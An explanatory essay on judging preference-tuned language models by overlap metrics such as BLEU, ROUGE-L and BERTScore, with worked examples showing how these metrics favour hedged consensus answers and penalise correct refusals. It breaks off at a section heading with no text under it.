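# Judging aligned language models by overlap with reference responses

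## Preference tuning, reference responses and the metrics that compare texts

In reference-based evaluation, a program compares each text a system writes with a stored text that somebody already considers good, and scores it higher the more similar the two are. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have used this method for more than twenty years, mostly with BLEU and ROUGE and more recently with BERTScore. Some studies now apply the same metrics to chat models after *preference tuning*, which is training on judgments of which of several responses is better. The stored text is then called a *reference response*, and its similarity to the model's answer is called *overlap*.

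Suppose a patient asks a chat model how to take some tablets, and the reference response in the test set is "Take the tablets with food twice a day". One model answers "Take the tablets with a meal twice daily", and another answers "Have them with breakfast and again with dinner". A pharmacist who accepts the reference would accept both answers, yet BLEU gives the first a middling score and the second a zero. Comparison with the reference could measure the soundness of the advice or only its closeness to one phrasing. To determine which, we need to know how the metrics count and what preference tuning changes in a model.

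### How preference tuning works

A language model pre-trained on a large body of text can continue any prompt, but often not with a helpful answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method OpenAI used to address this problem in GPT-3, with human judgments from about 40 contractors.

The work began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote the answers they wanted to see for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to give those answers a high probability, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). SFT resembles a reference-matching metric more than the later stages do, because its target is a stored text and its loss gives no direct credit for an equally good answer worded differently.

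Next came a reward model, which learns to give any response a numerical score. Contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs of a *chosen response* $y_w$ and a *rejected response* $y_l$. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

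$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. If one scores a point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. Only the difference in scores affects these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' answers averaged zero.

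In the last step the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards responses with high scores. A penalty holds the model back:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model made after SFT. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model in training has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could start producing texts unlike any that the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores for such texts are unreliable.

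Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each response's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

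The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference between two rewards. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly on a file of preference pairs. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response, and the loss is

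$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts that of the rejected one to a quarter, the loss falls even though the model is now less likely to write the chosen response. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning against a reward model therefore guarantees that the model will reproduce the chosen text.

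The frozen model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is called the *reference policy*. It is a model, which gives a probability to every possible text, whereas a reference response is a single text. The two are easy to confuse because Rafailov and colleagues use both senses of "reference" within a few pages. They measure how far a tuned model drifts from its reference policy, and for their dialogue tests they "use the preferred completions on the test as the reference". They also built the reference policy for those tests by fine-tuning a model on chosen responses, since no ready-made SFT model existed. A tuned model can stay close to its reference policy and still share hardly a phrase with the reference response to a given prompt.

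### BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore

BLEU counts *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4 it takes the share of the answer's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(C_{\mathrm{ans}}(g),\, C_{\mathrm{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} C_{\mathrm{ans}}(g)}$$

$C_{\mathrm{ans}}(g)$ and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}(g)$ are the numbers of times the *n*-gram $g$ occurs in the answer and in the reference. The minimum is the "clipping": an answer cannot collect credit by repeating a word more often than the reference does. BLEU then combines the four precisions in a geometric mean and multiplies by a brevity penalty:

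$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\right),\qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ that of the reference. The penalty is there because precision alone favours saying little. The one-word answer "Take" has a perfect word precision.

The answer "Take the tablets with a meal twice daily" has eight words, and six of them (*take, the, tablets, with, a, twice*) occur in the reference, so $p_1 = 6/8$. Three of its seven word pairs match, all from the opening, as do two of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. Both texts have eight words, so the brevity penalty is 1, and the score is the fourth root of $6/8 \times 3/7 \times 2/6 \times 1/5$, or about 0.38. An exact copy would score 1, so writing "a meal" for "food" and "daily" for "a day" lowers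 the score by about 0.62.

"Have them with breakfast and again with dinner" scores far lower. It contains "with" twice but the reference contains it only once, so clipping leaves one match out of eight words. No word pair matches, and a single zero among the four precisions makes their geometric mean zero. This matters less in BLEU's original use, where the metric adds up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. Anyone who scores chat answers one at a time has to smooth the precisions by replacing the zeros with small values, as *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does when it applies BLEU to instruction following.

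BLEU can also take several references. For each *n*-gram, it then uses the highest count found in any one of them, and it compares the answer's length with that of the reference closest in length. Adding "Have them with breakfast and with dinner" as a second reference raises the score of the same breakfast answer from 0 to 0.59.

ROUGE is a family of metrics that lean towards recall, the share of the reference that the answer covers. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

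$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{|\text{reference}|},\qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{|\text{answer}|},\qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The subsequence for the first tablets answer is "take the tablets with … twice", which is five words long. Recall, precision and their harmonic mean *F* are all 5/8.

Two bad answers make a useful comparison. One reverses the advice about food and the other breaks off halfway.

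| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-L (*F*) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the tablets with a meal twice daily | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Have them with breakfast and again with dinner | 0 | 0.13 |
| Take the tablets without food twice a day | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Take the tablets with | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The wrong instruction scores higher than both correct ones on both metrics, and the fragment scores higher than the first correct answer on ROUGE-L. Short sentences exaggerate the effect, since changing one word changes a large share of the *n*-grams. But neither formula distinguishes a word that reverses the meaning from one that doesn't affect it.

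Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, set out to fix the opposite fault, the penalty on paraphrase. Their example has the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings, lists of numbers by which a neural network represents each token in its context. Tokens with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. Let the reference have $m$ tokens with vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and the answer $k$ tokens with vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$, all scaled to length 1. Then

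$$R_{\mathrm{BERT}} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1\le j\le k}\, u_i\cdot v_j,\qquad P_{\mathrm{BERT}} = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{1\le i\le m}\, u_i\cdot v_j$$

Each token of one text pairs with its nearest neighbour in the other, and several tokens may share the same neighbour. The reported score is usually the harmonic mean of the two averages. "Meal" can pair with "food", and "daily" with "day", so the first tablets answer should lose much less than under BLEU.

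Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so they are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the average score $b$ over a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences. They proposed reporting recall as $(R_{\mathrm{BERT}} - b)/(1-b)$ and rescaling precision and *F* the same way. This spreads the scores out without changing how systems rank.

The original evidence for BERTScore comes from 363 translation and image-captioning systems. On German-to-English translation, the correlation between system scores and human ratings was 0.999 for BERTScore's *F* and 0.971 for BLEU. On Turkish-to-English, BERTScore's correlation was lower than BLEU's (0.499 against 0.657), but that result is shaky because it covers only five systems. *COMPASS* (2026), a framework for AI agents, still presents BERTScore with the same formulas and describes it as closer to human judgment than BLEU or ROUGE.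 A correlation measured on translations and captions may not hold for a chat model's answers, where two good responses may differ in content as well as wording.

### Scores that come from preferences

The reward model from preference tuning can also serve as an evaluation metric. It scores a response to a given prompt and needs no reference response. Using the same reward model for tuning and evaluation risks being circular, because the language model has been tuned to score well on it. For this reason, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, used one reward model in training and a different one in evaluation.

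An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to score a response or pick the better of two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. When they padded answers by restating a list in new words, two weaker judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Those models are old now, but *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) still lists answer order, length and a judge's bias toward its own output as the known weaknesses of pairwise judging. A common precaution is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

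A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which a person or an LLM judge prefers a model's response to a rival response. It depends on the rival and on the test material. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI's largest tuned model won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3, but 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. Rafailov and colleagues report that, with GPT-4 as the judge, their DPO model beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts about 61% of the time, and that the same model won 36% when tested on news articles.

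Those summary tests compared the model's summaries with reference responses. A model can raise its win rate in such a test by writing something better than the reference. But an overlap score measures similarity to the reference, so any answer that improves on the reference loses points for differing from it.

These scores are no better than the human judgments behind them, and people disagree. The contractors whose rankings trained OpenAI's reward model agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

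### Where reference responses come from

Annotators write some reference responses, such as the demonstrations from OpenAI's contractors. These are expensive, and each one records how one person chose to answer on one occasion.

A cheaper source of references is the chosen response in a preference dataset. Many studies use HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), a collection of about 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Each dialogue ends with two responses from a language model and a label for the one that a person preferred. The chosen response was preferred only to one particular alternative, and both may have been poor. Song and colleagues call the chosen response "Golden", but GPT-4 preferred their own tuned 7-billion-parameter model in 55% of cases and the golden response in 41%. Their human annotators called most comparisons a tie and split the rest almost evenly. A metric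 that gives its top score for matching the chosen response would lower a model's score for improving on it, just as it would for making mistakes.

References can also come from a stronger model. Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from Tulu 3, a public training collection in which people had written 45% of the stored responses and models such as ChatGPT the rest. They gathered further references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others. In a separate test of how well BLEU agrees with human preference, they started with 900 prompts and dropped the 11 that at least one of the reference-writing models declined to answer. This excluded few prompts, but all of them were ones where a refusal was a possible response.

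BLEU was introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE in 2004 for summarisation. In both tasks, a source text determines most of what a good output has to say, so Zhang and colleagues could reasonably describe the goal of the comparison as "semantic equivalence". A chat prompt seldom determines so much. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, 46% were open-ended generation, 11% were brainstorming and 4% were summarisation; translation had no category of its own. Zheng and colleagues call BLEU and ROUGE "ineffective" for open-ended questions. In the same year, Song and colleagues used BLEU to measure "text quality" for every method they tested on HH-RLHF, and reported it alongside the reward-model score.

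## What a model must say to score well against references

A model answers a test prompt without access to the reference response. At most, it can learn from training the range of answers that annotators tend to write, so a high score depends on its answer being similar, on average, to all the answers in that range. The behaviour that would maximise the score is the metric's *implicit target*. A team that reports BLEU has such a target, whether or not the team would defend it as a goal.

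### The consensus response

Write $p(r\mid x)$ for the probability that an annotator who sees the prompt $x$ writes the reference $r$, and $s(y,r)$ for the similarity between that reference and an answer $y$. The answer's expected score is

$$U(y) = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim p(r\mid x)}\big[s(y,r)\big] = \sum_r p(r\mid x)\,s(y,r)$$

A model can also vary its answers. If it gives $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, its expected score is $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,U(y)$, which is a weighted average of the values of $U$. No average can exceed its largest member, so the model does best by always giving

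$$y^* = \arg\max_y\, U(y)$$

This is the *consensus response*. The derivation does not require $y^*$ to be true, helpful, or something a person would ever have written.

Suppose someone asks how to tell a friend that they can't afford to come to her wedding. Half the annotators advise a phone call (family A), 30% advise a handwritten card (family B), and 20% advise proposing a separate celebration later (family C). All of this is sound advice. Suppose also that two answers from the same family have a similarity of 0.6, and two answers from different families 0.1. Then

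$$U(A) = 0.5\times0.6 + 0.3\times0.1 + 0.2\times0.1 = 0.35$$

and the same sum gives 0.25 for B and 0.20 for C. A model that reproduces the human mix earns $0.5\times0.35 + 0.3\times0.25 + 0.2\times0.20 = 0.29$. It loses to a model that recommends a phone call to everybody.

Both score lower than a model that hedges. Suppose that model answers, "There are many thoughtful ways to tell her, such as calling, writing or suggesting another time to celebrate", and that this answer's similarity to every family is 0.4. Its expected score is 0.40 whatever share of annotators falls in each family, although no annotator wrote anything like it. Since $U(A)$ equals 0.1 plus half of A's share, the phone call scores higher than the hedged answer only if more than 60% of annotators recommend it.

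A second annotator's answer follows the human mix, so on average it scores 0.29 against the first annotator's, well below the blend. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) reports roughly this comparison on tasks with several human texts per item, scoring each human text against the remaining ones and then doing the same for a system's output. On image captions, the humans got a BLEU of 19.5 and the system 30.3 (on a scale of 0 to 100), and BERTScore also put the system ahead, by 0.61 to 0.55. On Chinese-to-English translation, the BLEU gap was smaller, with 38.2 for the humans and 41.8 for the system, and two other metrics slightly favoured the humans. These results are what one would expect if variety lowers scores, but they don't prove that the systems had found a blend, because a system trained on captions from the same collection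 also picks up its style.

The same researchers then searched the training captions for a single sentence to submit for every item in a test set. On a collection of short videos, "A man is playing" reached a BLEU of 30.6, compared with 47.9 for a strong captioning model. On a test set of everyday conversations, replying "Where do you want to go?" to everything scored 3.8, compared with 4.5 for a trained baseline. The sentences they found rarely appeared in the references.

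Translation researchers deliberately maximise expected similarity through minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, in which a program looks for the output with the lowest expected error or, equivalently, the highest expected similarity. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied the method to translation. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) gives the ideal version, in which the references come from the distribution of human translations. This is the formula for $y^*$, restricted to a list of candidates. The human distribution is unknown, so in practice the program uses the model's own samples instead. It draws a batch of translations, computes the similarity of every pair, and returns the translation with the highest average similarity. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective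 for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this translation as the medoid, the most central point of the sample.

If a model's mistakes vary widely while its correct answers agree, the answer most similar to the others is probably correct. This argument for consensus is weaker when good answers also vary, as they do for the wedding, and it depends on how similarity is measured. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) collects evidence that MBR output takes on the biases of the metric used to select it. Sentences chosen with BLEU are shorter, while those chosen with COMET, a neural translation metric, contain more errors in names and numbers because COMET is not very sensitive to such errors. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) states that high consensus means high quality only if the metric is a good proxy for human preferences.

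### Several references for one prompt

One remedy is to store several references for each prompt and score each response against only the closest one, so that moderate similarity to all of them is no longer an advantage. If the wedding test set has one reference from each family, A, B and C all score 0.6, while the blend still scores 0.4.

The catch is that someone has to collect a reference from every family. Suppose the team instead asks $k$ annotators at random. If a share $q$ of annotators write answers from a given family, the references contain none from that family with probability $(1-q)^k$, and the expected score of an answer from it is

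$$0.6 - 0.5\,(1-q)^k$$

With four references, the phone call scores 0.57 and the card 0.48. The separate celebration scores 0.395, still slightly below the blend, and a fifth reference raises it to 0.44. Good but uncommon answers need many references to score well, and most chat test sets have only one per prompt.

BLEU doesn't pick the closest reference. It pools *n*-grams from all of them, so the opening of an answer can match one reference while its ending matches another. Suppose that a patient may take both daily tablets at either end of the day, and that the test set holds two references:

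- Take two tablets in the morning and none in the evening
- Take no tablets in the morning and two in the evening

A model gives the dangerous answer "Take two tablets in the morning and two in the evening", which doubles the dose. Every two-, three- and four-word sequence in that answer occurs in at least one of the references. Clipping counts only one of the two occurrences of "two", so the word precision is 10/11, and BLEU with both references pooled is the fourth root of that, or 0.98. The answer scores 0.70 against the first reference alone and 0.81 against the second alone.

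*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues) illustrates how combining references can go wrong with the example "I always invariably perpetually do", which takes a synonym from each of three references. The paper uses it to explain why BLEU doesn't reward an answer for covering all the references' words. BLEU's precisions for longer word sequences penalize that list of synonyms, but they don't penalize a join at a phrase that the references share. A companion paper, *Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002), says that high-scoring translations "tend to fluently splice reference translation snippets together".

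Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn give an extreme example in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They combined fragments of four references for one news sentence into a string that ends "he was would take carry him seemed quite when taken", and it earns the same BLEU score as a real system's translation. They add that each extra reference makes such accidents more likely. In translation the damage is limited because all the references express the same source sentence. But references for a request for advice can contradict one another, so a fluent response spliced from them may contradict itself.

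### Log-likelihood and exact match have other targets

A loss such as SFT's also compares a model with stored texts, so one might expect it to have the same target as overlap. It doesn't. Log-likelihood is a score for the model's probabilities, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference. On average over references,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p}\big[\log \pi(r\mid x)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi) - H(p)$$

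The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the annotators' answers are, and the model can't affect it. The score therefore peaks when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi$ equals $p$. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses this as its test of a sound metric for language modelling, which should give the best score only to a model that recovers the data distribution.

In the wedding example, if we treat each family as a single outcome, the human mix scores $0.5\ln0.5 + 0.3\ln0.3 + 0.2\ln0.2 = -1.03$. A model that advises a phone call 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly scores −1.26. One that always advises a phone call scores minus infinity, because it gives no probability to some references that occur.

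Exact match gives 1 to an answer identical to the reference and 0 to any other. An answer's expected score is therefore its probability among annotators, so a model scores best by giving the most common answer. In MBR decoding, exact match amounts to majority voting, which *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) calls a well-known and strong baseline. Exact match suits short answers, such as the result of a sum. Long answers are almost never identical, and one can be the most common just by chance. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found that the most likely outputs of translation models have so little probability that the top one is "essentially arbitrary".

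| What the model does | Average overlap with one reference | Best match among all three families | Exact match on the family | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −∞ |
| Human mix | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.38 | −1.03 |
| Always the blend | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −∞ |

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* also shows how to fix exact match, using the Brier score, a classic measure of forecasts. The method samples two answers from the model, adds a point for each one that matches the reference, and subtracts a point if the two match each other. On average, always advising a phone call now scores $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$, and the human mix scores $0.38 + 0.38 - 0.38 = 0.38$. The subtraction penalizes the model for repeating itself. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore have no such term, so they don't penalize a model for giving every user the same advice.

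### Resembling people and pleasing them

People who report overlap with human references sometimes take it as a sign that a model writes like people do, and sometimes as a sign that people would like what it writes. These are different properties, since someone may answer a stranger's question online briefly and a bit carelessly but want patience and detail from an assistant.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, make the distinction exact. They start from the objective of preference tuning and suppose that the reference policy already reproduces the distribution of human answers, $p_H$. The exact solution that DPO builds on then becomes

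$$p_P(y\mid x) \propto p_H(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This equals $p_H$ only if people like all the answers equally. Any preference moves the target away from how people write, even if people wrote every answer and cast every vote. The researchers call the divergence between the two distributions the Turing-test gap.

In the wedding example, suppose readers like the separate celebration best and its reward is exactly $\beta$ higher than the others'. Preference tuning multiplies that family's share by $e \approx 2.72$ and rescales the shares, giving 37% phone calls, 22% cards and 40% separate celebrations. The model now gives the best-liked advice twice as often as before, but its expected overlap with the annotators' references falls from 0.29 to 0.27.

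Using chosen responses as references would give more weight to what people like, but average overlap would still favor consensus. If the references follow the new shares, a model that matches those shares exactly scores 0.28, while the blend still scores 0.40. The model with the highest average overlap is neither the one that most resembles people nor the one they like best.

Yuan and colleagues tested their theory on answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and Stack Exchange. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the same human answers, weighting them equally in one run and giving popular answers extra weight in another. At full strength, the extra weight made unseen human answers less probable in all four combinations of model and dataset. Favouring unpopular answers had the same effect, as did randomly shuffling the weights in all forty runs that tried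 it, so uneven weighting is enough to lower the probability, whichever answers it favours.

DPO on pairs of human answers had the same effect on likelihood whether it started from the original models or from models that had already been through SFT on the human answers. But its effect on the text the models generated depended on the starting point. After SFT, DPO moved the text away from human answers in all four settings. From the original models, it moved the text closer in three of the four, apparently because those models had not yet learned from human answers and the DPO pairs supplied some. So preference tuning doesn't always make a model less human-like.

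Similarly, readers can recognise human text without preferring it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 annotators with experience of language models identified the human text 87.6% of the time on average across nine languages. But their preferences split about evenly between human and machine text, and leaned towards the machine when they couldn't tell which was which. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues cut laboured explanations from model-written answers to forum questions. Evaluators preferred the revised answers to human-written ones in 67.4% of comparisons, though they more often took the human-written ones for human work. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners judged synthetic voices more human-like than an actor's 19% of the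 time, but preferred them 36% of the time.

Training against an LLM judge can widen the gap further. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to score well with an LLM judge. Their scores rose throughout training, but the real human replies became far less probable under the models, which had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies.

A reply can also be similar to a reference without seeming human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, asked models to reply as a particular Reddit user would. An LLM judge scored how much of the real reply's content each attempt captured, and separately how human it seemed. OpenAI's GPT-5 did notably well on content, probably because its long replies mentioned so much that they happened to cover more of the real user's points, but the same wordiness made it seem less human.

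### The argument from overlap to alignment

Studies that report overlap as evidence of alignment rarely spell out the reasoning. It seems to need three premises:

1. The reference response is good.
2. Good answers lie closer to the reference than bad answers do.
3. The metric detects that closeness.

If all the premises hold, a model with higher average overlap gives better answers, and so is better aligned. This reasoning comes from translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues said their method needed a corpus of good human translations and a numerical measure of closeness, which correspond to the first and third premises. The second premise corresponds to their "central idea" that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional one.

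The first premise can fail because people don't choose responses for quality alone. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that people rate assertive answers as more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with them. A response labeled "preferred" may have been chosen for such reasons. A team can check its references and remove the bad ones, but this can't establish the second premise, which is about all possible answers. How well the second premise holds depends on what the prompt asks for.

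Bad advice can score higher than good advice. "Phone her an hour before the ceremony" is bad advice, but it resembles the phone-call answers in family A in both topic and wording. If its similarity is 0.5 to family A and 0.1 to the others, its expected score is 0.30, while the handwritten card, which is good advice, scores 0.25. A better metric wouldn't help much here, because the bad advice is closer in content to what most annotators recommended. The second premise holds for gross failures. A reply about football, or one in the wrong language, is far from every reference, so overlap can separate a broken model from a working one. Two competently tuned models seldom differ in that way. Refusals, discussed in a later section, are a further problem for the premise.

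In creative writing, there is almost no reason to think that a response closer to the reference is better. If the reference is a short poem about the sea, a copy with one clumsy line overlaps with it much more than an excellent poem about a fisherman's boots does. Readers often value originality, which usually means differing from what other people wrote. Caglayan and colleagues cite earlier work on image captions that found that CIDEr, a metric built around consensus among references, penalises varied output.

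Factual questions are the most favourable case, at least when they have a single answer. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", correct answers agree with it in meaning and wrong ones contradict it. Here the weak point is the third premise. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has a BLEU of 0.76 and a ROUGE-L of 0.83. The one-word answer "Canberra" has a BLEU of 0 and a ROUGE-L of 0.29. (And a question such as "Name a prime number" breaks the second premise after all, since 13 is no closer to a reference of 7 than 9 is.)

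Changing a word that is crucial to the meaning can barely change the score. When Caglayan and colleagues replaced "woman" with "man" throughout a set of human-written captions, BLEU fell only from 19.96 to 19.63 and BERTScore from 0.551 to 0.549. Replacing every "a" with a meaningless token cut BLEU from 19.95 to 9.20. Callison-Burch and colleagues describe an example from a real translation contest, in which the reference stated that an Iranian minister would boycott a conference. One system's output did not convey the boycott but matched 27 words of the references, while another conveyed it in different words and matched 24. Judges rated how well each output conveyed the meaning, giving the first 2 and 3 out of 5 and the second 4 and 5.

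Averaging overlap scores over a test corpus cancels out accidental differences in phrasing between systems, but not differences that go in the same direction on every prompt. Defenders of overlap can reply that one answer's score therefore means little, and Papineni, Roukos and colleagues said that BLEU has to agree with human judgment only on average over a corpus. But preference tuning is meant to produce differences of the second kind. A model that has learned to suggest separate celebrations loses a little overlap each time it does, and a larger test set only measures that loss more precisely. A later section covers the evidence on how far overlap agrees with human judgment in practice.

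### How an evaluation metric shapes a model

If a team trains on preferences and computes BLEU only afterwards, the metric doesn't influence any single training step, but it can still influence which model the team ends up with.

Teams usually choose a model from many candidates. They save checkpoints regularly during a training run, keep the one with the best validation score, then repeat the run with different settings and keep the best of those. Suppose a team trains the wedding model with no preference tuning, with half the strength used in the example above, and with the full strength. The expected overlaps are 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27, respectively. If the team selects for the highest overlap, it will choose no preference tuning, even though each increase in strength made the best-liked advice more common. If one of the checkpoints happens to have drifted into giving the all-purpose blend,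 the team will choose that one instead.

Selecting a model by overlap shapes the result less than training on overlap directly, because selection can only pick among models that training has already produced. The effect may be slight with three checkpoints, but hundreds of runs leave more room to find a model that suits the metric. The metric also influences later research, since other researchers tend to build on the tuning method that scores highest in a paper's table.

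BLEU's inventors wanted a quick score that would let developers "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" day to day. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) likewise gives benchmarking and tuning algorithms as reasons text-generation researchers need automatic metrics. Four years after BLEU appeared, Callison-Burch and colleagues argued that researchers who relied on it had also rejected good ideas, and that some lines of translation research had looked unpromising only because they failed to raise BLEU scores.

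## Correct refusals that share few words

Treating overlap as evidence of alignment assumes that good answers share more words with the reference than bad ones do. This assumption is less reliable for harmful requests than for requests for advice. A model can refuse in many ways that have no words in common, and changing a single word can turn a refusal into an offer of help.

### The forms of a correct response

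Suppose someone asks a chat model how to get into a former partner's email account, and the reference response is "I can't help with that request". The table lists five other acceptable openings and one unacceptable one, each with its ROUGE-L score against the reference.

| Form | Opening | ROUGE-L (*F*) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Sorry, I won't assist with this | 0.33 |
| Refusal with a reason | No, because reading another person's email without permission is usually a crime | 0 |
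| Safer alternative | If you need the shared photos, ask her to send copies | 0 |
| Partial answer | Her account is private, but here is how to secure your own | 0 |
| Redirection to help | If you feel unsafe, a domestic abuse helpline can advise you | 0 |
| Compliance | I can help with that request | 0.83 |

The best of the five responses depends on who is asking. Someone who wants old photographs back needs a different response from someone who is afraid of a violent ex-partner, and a bare refusal does little for either. A test set with one reference per prompt includes only one of the five, so the others score near zero on overlap.

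Sorting responses into "refused" and "complied" is also too coarse. In 2025 OpenAI described safe completions, a training method for GPT-5. Earlier safety training taught models either to answer in full or to refuse, while the newer method rewards the most helpful response whose content stays within safety limits. For example, a question about how a poison works may come from a student, a worried parent or a poisoner. A good response might explain the symptoms and where to get treatment but leave out the doses, which is neither a refusal nor full compliance.

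Even plain refusals can differ in quality. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. Two of the responses they print refuse a request for a script that attacks software. The first apologises, says that the task needs knowledge the model lacks, and suggests finding someone with the expertise. The second calls the request inappropriate and points to the terms of service. GPT-4o gave the first a 2 and the second a 1, perhaps because the first directs the user to someone who could write the script.

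### Scoring refusals with ROUGE-L

The compliant opening in the table scores highest because it repeats five of the reference's six words in order, so its recall, precision and *F* are all 5/6. The bare refusal shares only "I" and "with", so it scores 2/6. BLEU gives the compliant opening 0.54 and all five correct responses 0. Splitting words at the apostrophe, as some ROUGE programs do, doesn't fix this. "Can't" becomes "can" and "t", so every word of the compliant opening occurs in the reference and its score rises to 0.92, compared with 0.43 for the bare refusal.

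A model that complies writes more than six words. If it adds another 94, none of which match the reference, recall stays at 5/6, but precision drops to 5/100 and *F* to 0.09. A refusal that opens with the exact words of the reference, followed by 94 words of reasons and alternatives, has a recall of 1, a precision of 6/100 and an *F* of 0.11. With a reference this short, *F* depends mostly on the length of the response, so a full harmful answer and a careful refusal score almost the same, and both score well below a curt "Sorry, I won't assist with this".

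Storing more references only partly helps. If each response is scored against its closest reference, adding "Sorry, I won't assist with this" to the test set raises the bare refusal's score to 1. But extra references can't lower the score of the compliant opening, which stays at 0.83.

### Embeddings and negation

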